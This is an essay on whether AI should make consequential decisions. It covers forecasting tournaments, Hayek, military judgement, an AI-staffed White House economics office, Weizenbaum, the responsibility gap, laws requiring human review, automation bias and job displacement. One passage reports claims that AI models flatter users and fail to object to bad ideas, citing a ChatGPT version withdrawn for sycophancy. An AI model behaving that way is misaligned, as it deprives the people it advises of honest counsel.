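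Four thousand families is a small number for machine learning, and richer data might allow better predictions. But the teams knew far more about each child than a school or welfare office normally does, and agencies already use such predictions to make decisions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines programs that predict what an individual will do and use the prediction to decide how to treat that person, for instance whether to jail a defendant before trial or investigate a family for neglect. The paper lists seven flaws that recur in these programs. They include weak predictions, a mismatch between what the program predicts and what the agency cares about, and the difficulty of contesting a decision.

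Another flaw is that a decision-maker can have an accurate prediction and still not know what to do. If a program correctly predicts that a defendant will miss a court date, a judge might jail him or have him sent text message reminders, which reduced missed court dates by about a fifth in an experiment in New York City. To choose, the judge needs to know what effect each option would have, but the prediction covers only what will happen if nothing changes.

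Most of these flaws affect human decision-makers as well. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found that COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, was right about 65 percent of the time. People recruited online, who saw only a short description of each defendant, were right about 63 percent of the time individually and 67 percent when they voted in groups. In New York, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that an algorithm choosing which defendants to jail could have reduced crime by up to 25 percent without jailing more people than the judges did. They had to estimate this because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, but the result does not support the idea that judges see something in a defendant that a machine would miss.

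Unpredictability therefore gives people no advantage over machines as predictors, but it removes the main reason for buying the machine, which is its accuracy. If a complicated program is barely more accurate than a formula with four variables, an agency could use a simple published rule, hold a lottery or offer help to everyone. A program also makes the same mistakes in every office that uses it, whereas the mistakes of different caseworkers partly cancel out.

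### Forecasting tournaments

Public events are easier to predict than individual lives, and AI has become very good at predicting them. On 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Over about four months, hundreds of entrants had forecast events such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

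The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best human forecasters. Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, in which ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better:

| Tournament | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
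| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals were still ahead in the summer, but by a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. This doesn't prove that the teams were equal. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every AI system, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

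A second benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 its organisers announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

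Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. *Not So Fast* also cites professionals' large lead in earlier Metaculus tournaments, but that lead had nearly disappeared by the spring of 2026.

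Even if people remain slightly better forecasters than AI, few customers will pay for the difference. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, a competitor of FutureSearch, now thinks that intuitive judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to believe. By judgement he means a feel for how events usually turn out, not a sense of what matters. He argues in Telling the Future that people often use intuition because they lack time for the analysis, and that an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic. He thinks deciding how to use a forecast may now be harder than producing one.

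Decision-makers usually want to know what would happen if they acted, and the tournaments provide little evidence of how well AI can predict that. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still worse than superforecasters at these questions.

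A good conditional forecast can also mislead. If voters tend to remove the governing party when the economy is weak, a victory for the opposition will predict a weak economy without causing one. An AI system could try to separate correlation from causation by forecasting every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast, but a machine just needs more computing. Nobody knows how well this works. The institute is testing AI on a Civilization-style computer game because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

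Good forecasters, both human and AI, have done badly at predicting AI's own progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. Astral Codex Ten lists this among their failures. They usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly, which may work badly when a field is changing fast. Some people who reasoned from a theory of why AI improves did better. Felin and Holweg have this kind of case in mind, but here human superforecasters relied too much on the past as well.

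### Hayek and the AI planner

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason to doubt that one decision-maker could run an economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows something about a particular place and moment. A shipper, for example, knows which boat is leaving half empty. No planner could collect all this knowledge, but prices make collecting it unnecessary. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without knowing why the price rose.

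The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1967 that a computer could solve the equations of supply and demand in less than a second. Today's AI could also read purchase records, messages and sensor readings from much of the economy. This partly answers Hayek, since databases now hold a lot of the kind of knowledge that was scattered in 1945. But AI can't read what people never record, and people may mislead a planner who decides how much they receive.

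Hayek's later point is harder to answer. In 1968 he described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. A commuter may not know what she would pay for a new bus route until a company offers it, and no amount of past data contains her answer. An AI planner could experiment with routes and fares, as online shops already do, but it would still be discovering the answer through trade. If it owned every bus company, no rival would expose its mistakes.

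This argument counts against central planning by a committee or a machine, but it doesn't show that traders must be human. If thousands of separate AI systems ran companies and traded for different owners, prices would still form and the systems would still discover things by competing. People would have to remain as customers with wants of their own, but they would not have to make the business decisions.

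Forecasting offers some evidence for Hayek's view of prices. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters and found that none had beaten that price after correcting for the number of comparisons. The best AI system and the typical superforecaster came close. One older model, GPT-4.5, mostly copied the market price. Good Judgment notes that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. When the Financial Times tested an AI system on American interest rate decisions, the system matched the market but, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices.

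Copying the market works only while someone else does the research. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that if prices already contained all information, nobody would have a reason to pay for more of it, and prices would stop being informative. If every trader copied the market, prices would reflect nothing new. AI traders don't have to copy it, though. FutureSearch's portfolio of bets gained 6 percent in about three months, and a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second return is one of the best in the market's history, so luck probably explains much of it, but we would expect profits like these if some systems find things the market has missed.

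### Decisions in war

War combines poor data with disagreement over aims. Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay apply the division between prediction and judgement to it in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue that AI makes people more important in war, and they sort military decisions by two conditions:

| | Clear aims | Contested aims |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Machines can decide | People and machines work together |
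| **Poor data** | Automation is premature | People decide |

Supplying spare parts is close to the top left corner, because the army has years of records and everyone wants the trucks to run. Strategy belongs in the bottom right. Wars are rare and differ from one another, enemies hide and deceive, and officers on the same side may disagree about how many lives a bridge is worth. An enemy who knows that an army relies on AI can also feed the AI false data.

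Some kinds of data are plentiful in war. Reuters reported in 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of drone footage, which developers could use to train software to recognise targets. Narrow tasks can therefore move from the bottom row to the top within a few years. Strategic decisions are much less likely to move, because a country would have to fight many similar wars to produce the data.

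Poor data also hurts human commanders, who have often misjudged their enemies badly. So the case for people has to depend on contested aims and on the ability to reason about an opponent who has not behaved this way before. That case also concerns what would work well rather than what armies will do. A general who fears that the enemy's machines will act faster may automate too early, which is the mistake shown in the bottom left corner of the table.

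### Could AI advise the president?

The economist Jason Furman has argued that AI could do some parts of high-level advice. From 2013 to early 2017 he chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, a White House office of about 35 people that analyses policy for the president. In October 2026 he said that if he were running it again, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose AI over 20 of its staff. After many economists objected, he went further in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), arguing that about ten people with AI could do most of what the 35 had done.

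Furman worked at the council as a junior economist in the 1990s, tracking data, writing memos and drafting speeches. He thinks AI could do 95 percent of that job if senior people directed it. The other 5 percent was helping his boss on trips, once by finding him a new tie. He thinks AI could not do the chair's job because the chair mostly attends meetings, briefs the president, testifies to Congress and persuades people, not because the chair is cleverer. For the same reason, he expects junior staff at the National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions, to be safer from AI than some senior economists at his old office.

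Furman would therefore reserve for people the work that involves dealing with other people, not all work that requires judgement. An economist exercises judgement when deciding which of several explanations to put in a memo, for example, but Furman would give much of that work to AI.

The 95 percent is Furman's estimate, and the available tests suggest it is too high. Epoch AI's research is similar to the council's, and its staff would not have accepted any of the models' work without revision. Furman also built a system that wrote a 65-page economics paper in about six hours from a short prompt. He judged the paper below the standard of a mid-level journal, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). But ten experienced people could correct many flawed drafts, so his claim about the size of the office could be right even if his estimate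 for the junior job is wrong.

Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, replied that its work involves more than analysis. Presidents want to know how a jobs report fits their agenda and that day's trip, and he expects AI to remain bad at reading the room. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) quotes him as admitting he is far from an expert on AI. Part of the difficulty is that a chatbot doesn't have access to what was said in meetings. A system with transcripts of the meetings and years of marked-up memos could learn a good deal about what a president wants.

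Claudia Sahm, who worked at the council and later devised a well-known recession indicator, thinks its most important task is to stop bad ideas. In Mint's *AI advising the White House?*, she recalls that the Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow was proudest of a memo he wrote there in the 1960s against widening the Panama Canal with an atomic bomb. She says AI models tend not to object to bad ideas. Her complaint has some basis, since OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT in 2025 because it flattered users too much. Developers can train models to disagree more, but whoever controls a model can also tell it not to. It is harder to silence a professor who is on leave from a university and has a job to go back to.

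In Sahm's other example, nearly half of Americans said in a survey that they could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. The president asked how this could be true seven years into a recovery, and the economists had no good answer. Sahm says AI would have sped up the data work but could not have given a better answer, "because nobody had one yet". The mathematical results are a reason to doubt this, since nobody had those answers either, but no program could have scored explanations of the $400 figure the way AlphaEvolve scores its algorithms. To explain the figure, somebody had to ask people better questions, and a few years later Sahm was running the survey.

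Others expect AI to increase the demand for economists. Casey Mulligan, who served on the council in President Trump's first term, says that when he built AI tools at two federal offices, the economists worked faster, more people asked for their help, and the offices needed more economists. Furman's claim was about how many people it would take to do the old work, so Mulligan's experience doesn't contradict it, but it does suggest that an office might respond to AI by doing more work.

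Furman and his critics agree that a smaller staff would train fewer future experts. Sahm pointed out to him that several of his former staff went on to run research institutes and serve in later administrations. The economist Anna Wong fears that if young experts stop replacing old ones, AI systems will supply the ideas as well as the analysis, and Irwin quotes her as calling this "a disaster waiting to happen". The ten people on Furman's smaller council would need to tell a sound memo from one that only looks sound. Furman learned to do this by writing memos for Joseph Stiglitz and Janet Yellen, a job he thinks AI could now do.

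## Must some decisions stay with a person who can be held responsible?

Furman would keep people for work he thinks they do better than AI. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought some decisions should not go to a machine even if it could make them well.

In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing what people typed as questions. It understood nothing, yet people quickly confided in it, which startled him. His 1976 book on computers and human reason distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computation that someone can program, while choosing depends on judgement, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions.

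In these terms, a program could decide which sentence best fits a court's guidelines, but only a person could choose to send someone to prison. *The Limits of Computation* quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions, and may even reach "correct" ones, but says they "ought not be given such tasks".

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", took the book to mean that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) rejected this reading and repeated that he saw no limit in principle to a computer's intelligence. He was willing to consider an advanced robot "a kind of animal", according to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025). But he thought a computer would learn about the world so differently from a person that its intelligence would always be alien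 to some human concerns.

Weizenbaum and McCarthy argued most directly about psychotherapy. McCarthy couldn't see what was wrong with a program that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" some disorders too, and that a machine's patients would come to see themselves as mere objects. Restrepo's imaginary AI therapist, which matches the best in the world, would not have changed his mind. However, his objection is partly a prediction about patients, and researchers could test it by asking them. If people came away from machine therapy feeling no less human, the objection would be much weaker.

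The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguished the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. Many people may have the ability to make a president's decisions, but only one at a time has the power. Moor thought we should judge a machine's ability by evidence. Its record is enough when it bets on horse races, but when it grades students, and nobody can say exactly which answer is correct, we should also look at the reasons it gives. MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics, could explain its advice, and in a preliminary evaluation experts accepted 75 percent of the treatments it recommended. Moor saw no need for a machine to reason as people do if its method worked reliably.

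This weakens Weizenbaum's complaint that machines reason in alien ways. But Moor's distinction also shows why greater ability does not by itself settle whether a machine should decide. A law professor may understand sentencing better than any judge, yet she can't send anyone to prison, because nobody has appointed her a judge. A program that passed better sentences than any judge would also lack that power until a legislature granted it. Whether the legislature should do so depends on what else people want from a judge, including that the judge can be held responsible for the sentence.

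Weizenbaum's objection therefore applies however capable AI becomes, but acting on it does more harm as AI improves. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right that an algorithm could reduce crime without jailing more defendants, leaving the decision to judges allows crimes that could have been prevented. Anyone who insists on a human judge has to say how many of those crimes they would accept to keep one.

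### When nobody is to blame

Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that humans would no longer be responsible for "what the machine says". *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) turned this worry into an argument. It holds that we can fairly blame someone for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With ordinary products, we can use this condition to decide whom to blame. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because people don't expect candles to explode.

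Machines that learn make it harder to hold someone responsible. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The building's owner did not choose this behaviour. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and a machine that learns by trial and error must make some mistakes. If neither had enough control over the lift, it would be unjust to blame either, a problem Matthias calls the responsibility gap.

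Having a person approve everything the machine does would often defeat the machine's purpose. Matthias also describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If every such program came with an expert to check it, nobody would need the program. Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines is "not a realistic option", so societies will have to find another way to deal with the responsibility gap.

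The philosopher Robert Sparrow draws the opposite conclusion about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmer and the commanding officer did not control the weapon's choice of target, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for deaths like these, so armies should not use such weapons.

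The gap is narrower for today's language models than for Matthias's lift. A model's weights do not change while it works, so a company can test the same model that it will use. Nobody can tell from the weights what the model will do in a particular new case, but the company can measure how often it fails. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they guarantee nothing about the individual case. Yet we often blame people for taking statistical risks. We blame a drunk driver for the risk he takes, though he doesn't know whether he will hit anyone. Similarly, a firm that knows its software gets one refund in twenty wrong and lets it run unchecked is to blame for accepting the risk, even though it can't predict which customers will suffer. The gap remains only for kinds of harm that careful testing would not have revealed.

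### Making the owner or maker pay

One way to deal with this harm is strict liability, under which the owner or maker has to pay for it even if they were not at fault, as the owners of dangerous animals do in many countries. The EU has partly adopted this approach. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

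Strict liability also gives firms a reason to prevent accidents for which nobody would blame them. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $5 million accident, so its owner would pay an average of $50,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $20,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.2 percent would lower that average by $40,000, so the owner should buy it.

Courts can also refuse to hold a machine responsible in place of the company that uses it. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a grieving passenger about discounted fares, and the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

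Most people would probably want only money after a wrong refund or a missed meeting. Someone mistakenly imprisoned for a year may also want an explanation, an apology and the removal of whoever was responsible. In Sparrow's example, a cheque to the soldiers' families would be inadequate. The responsibility gap is therefore most serious in punishment and war, and much less so in ordinary commerce.

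For most jobs, strict liability makes it easier to replace people. Once a company can insure itself against its machines' mistakes, it no longer needs an employee to answer for them. Passengers ride in Waymo's taxis, for example, even though there is no driver to blame.

### What the law requires

Legislators have often required a person's involvement as well. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as a refusal of credit does. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

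Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so much depends on how courts interpret that word. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, that producing a score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. In the same year a Dutch appeal court found that Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated decision, because its staff had played little more than a symbolic part. A company cannot avoid Article 22 just by having someone formally approve what the software decides, at least if the people affected go to court.

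Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, promoting and firing workers. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Employers and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

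From July 2027, California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), if an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate it using the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't do this, or finds the output misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags a worker as chronically absent when the worker's file shows protected leave. The employer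 may not use that flag to discipline or fire the worker.

Corroboration is a stronger duty than approval, because the reviewer has to find a reason to agree. But the reviewer may use the same information as the software, and so could miss a mistake in the timecards. An employer could also claim that the output was not the primary consideration, but one of several. An earlier version of the bill would have closed both loopholes. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, it required an independent human investigation whenever an employer used the output to assist in such a decision.

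Neither the Californian law nor the EU's rules prevent an employer from replacing its staff with AI. A second Californian law requires employers to disclose automation in notices of mass layoffs, identifying the jobs affected and the technology replacing them. An employer could therefore replace a whole department with software after giving notice, but it could not let software alone fire an employee for absence.

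Some other laws Newsom signed do reserve work for people. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that one bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that another stops lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI. But if a lawyer can comply by revising an AI's drafts, a firm may need fewer lawyers for the same number of briefs.

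### Do reviewers disagree with the machine?

These rules keep people in charge only if reviewers notice when the machine is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced dropped from 82 percent to only 46 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

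A heavy workload can make human review meaningless. Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a program that flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process, but if the figures are right, the doctors can't have read the patients' files.

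People don't always defer. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made some risk scores incorrect. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones. They had other information about each family, so they could judge a case without the score. Independent information is not always enough, though, since the radiologists also had the mammograms. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect.

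Many decisions could be affected. In an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), 90 percent of American managers said they had at least one automated management tool in place, compared with 79 percent in Europe and 40 percent in Japan. Managers who have these tools don't necessarily follow them, but the survey suggests that human review will have to work in ordinary offices as well as in courts and hospitals.

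An employer could test whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays they examine. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to trust the machine, but it does not require a test like this. Careful reviewers also cost money, which gives employers a reason not to check how careful theirs are.

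### Blame without control

A reviewer who has no real control may still get the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and left the pilots to fly. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started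 again.

American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. But Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish cites research showing that people lose skills when automation takes over and are bad at suddenly taking control in an emergency. The pilots made a fatal mistake in a situation that other people had designed.

The same thing happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had failed to recognise the woman, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver was apparently watching a television programme, so she was partly to blame, but Uber had asked her to monitor a machine that seldom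 needs help, which people do badly. Prosecutors later charged her but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the software. Elish points out that the machine's operators could not have seen the fault, and that investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard about it. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, but she objects to how people distribute the blame.

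Her argument is a serious problem for laws that require a human signature. If Matthias is right that blame is fair only where there is control, a reviewer with a second or two for each case cannot fill the responsibility gap, and the law would only provide someone to punish. A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for a decision only with enough time, independent information and the authority to say no.

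The executive who bought the system and set the reviewers' workload had more control than the reviewers did, so it may often be fairer to hold the executive responsible. But one executive can answer for a million automated decisions, which would meet the demand for a responsible person while leaving very little of the work to people. The case for involving a person in each decision is stronger where someone has a right to a hearing, as a defendant does before being sentenced.

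### Rules can be repealed

Legislatures can weaken all these protections, and some already have. Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but a 2025 law replaced it with rules that allow most fully automated decisions. People can still ask for human intervention, and stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that companies may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could make it.

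California's law is also much narrower than its supporters first wanted. Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill that covered hiring and promotion as well as firing, and protected contractors as well as employees. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, quotes him as calling its restrictions "overly broad". Employers can also make a rule requiring human review ineffective by giving reviewers more cases than they can read. Competition puts further pressure on human review, because a firm that waits for a person to decide may lose business to one that doesn't.

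Still, some rules are getting stronger. California had no such law on dismissals until September 2026, and ITPro reports that a handful of other states are considering similar ones. People sometimes keep an inefficient procedure for a long time because they think it is right. The United States has kept juries for more than two centuries, even though they are slower than a judge sitting alone. Weizenbaum's argument gives voters a reason to refuse to hand certain decisions to machines, but it does not guarantee that they will refuse or show that the machines would fail.

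Even a permanent refusal to hand such decisions to AI would protect fewer jobs than it might seem to. A court that had to keep its human judges could still use AI to research the law, summarise the evidence and draft the judgments. Each judge could then hear more cases, and the court would need fewer clerks.

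## Can AI cost jobs and damage security without replacing people in general?

The clerks in such a court would lose their jobs to software that could not do a judge's work, and perhaps not all of a clerk's. An employer can cut staff once it can manage with fewer people, or believes it can, even if the software can't do everything the staff did. A program can also do serious damage to security with a single skill that works only some of the time.

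Even alarming forecasts of job losses fall well short of AI replacing all workers. In the most extreme of Anthropic's three scenarios for the economy, according to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, AI becomes more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge work, and nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9 percent of American workers, or 15 million people, over a decade. IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) explains that this means workers leaving their current jobs, not becoming permanently unemployed.

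### Machines that are only slightly cheaper

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo coined the term "so-so automation" for machines that are just cheap enough to replace workers but add little to output. Their examples include self-checkout kiosks and automated telephone services.

Suppose a company answers a million customer calls a year and pays workers $5 per call. A machine that costs $4.80 per call would eliminate $5 million in wages but save only $200,000. A machine that costs 50 cents per call would eliminate the same wages but save $4.5 million. The company's owners or customers could spend those savings on other things, and some of that money would pay other workers.

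In a simple version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, people do a share s of all tasks, each task receives a fixed share of spending, and the supply of labour and capital is fixed. If machines take over a further small share Δ of the tasks, total demand for labour changes by about

Δ × [ln(cost with a person / cost with a machine) − 1/s].

The logarithm is the gain in output, which increases demand for workers in all the remaining tasks, and 1/s is workers' loss of the automated tasks. If people do 60 percent of tasks, 1/s is 1.67, and a machine has to be about 5.3 times cheaper than a person before workers as a group gain from it. Giving 1 percent of all tasks to machines like the $4.80 one would reduce demand for labour by 1.6 percent and raise output by 0.04 percent. Machines like the 50-cent one would increase demand for labour by 0.6 percent and output by 2.3 percent. The formula leaves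 out new kinds of work, which Acemoglu and Restrepo think made up for much of the displacement in the past.

If AI remains mediocre, more of its uses will be so-so, and workers will lose tasks without the growth that could create other jobs, so its mediocrity is little reassurance. This may not happen on a large scale, mainly because a company gains little from a machine that saves 4 percent, and a few expensive errors would wipe out the saving. But a company doesn't always bear all the losses from a worse service. Customers do part of the work at a self-checkout, and a caller who spends twenty minutes trying to get help from an automated phone line isn't compensated for the time.

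### Fewer workers, each doing more

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* concludes that AI is changing work without eliminating whole occupations. But an occupation can survive while employing far fewer people.

Whether it does depends largely on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose AI lets each translator do 1.5 times as much work, and competition lowers the price of translation by a third. If a 1 percent fall in price raises demand by about ε percent, the number of translators changes by a factor of

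1.5^(ε − 1).

Employment falls by 18 percent if ε is 0.5, stays the same if ε is 1, and rises by 50 percent if ε is 2. AI doesn't do a translator's whole job in any of these cases.

Goldman's economists warn that companies may automate faster in a recession, when weak demand pushes them to cut costs. Their study of past automation found that workers displaced by machines often lost more earnings than people who lost their jobs for other reasons. A worker could therefore suffer lasting harm even if the economy eventually created as many jobs as it lost.

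### When the manager is wrong

In a 2026 book on AI quoted by Truthdig, the writer Cory Doctorow argues that many people will lose their jobs to AI that can't do those jobs, because a salesman will persuade "their credulous bosses" that it can. If he is right, workers' job security depends on what their managers believe about AI, and tests of what AI can do offer little protection.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in July 2025 after introducing an automated voice system. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the workers' union said calls were increasing. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs had not been redundant and offered to let the workers stay.

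The Swedish payments company Klarna claimed in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, but it did not return to its old size. Its workforce had fallen from about 5,500 to 3,400 in the two years to the end of 2024, mostly because it stopped replacing people who left.

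Two cases can't show how common such mistakes are, because public reversals make the news, while companies that replace staff successfully or put up with worse service usually don't. Competition should correct the worst mistakes, since customers can leave a bank that doesn't answer the phone, but by the time it does, some of the former staff will have taken worse jobs or moved away.

Managers can also use AI against workers without replacing anybody. Truthdig argues that the threat of automation helps employers hold down pay, and cites an estimate by the investment firm Apollo that real wage growth in the occupations most exposed to AI has declined by 6.7 percent since 2023. That estimate doesn't show that threats caused the decline. American payroll records also show little change in base pay so far.

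### Young workers in exposed jobs

Those payroll records are the best-known evidence that AI is already eliminating jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates the 2025 study of early-career workers that Schaal cited. It uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other companies. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, and compares how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

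Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 by the same measure. The 13 percent in the 2025 study was adjusted for changes at each firm. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

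The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. It appears in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mostly to assist with their own work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the study, adds that employment has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. This fits the argument that AI has trouble learning what people can't write down, but graduates who have yet to acquire such knowledge don't benefit.

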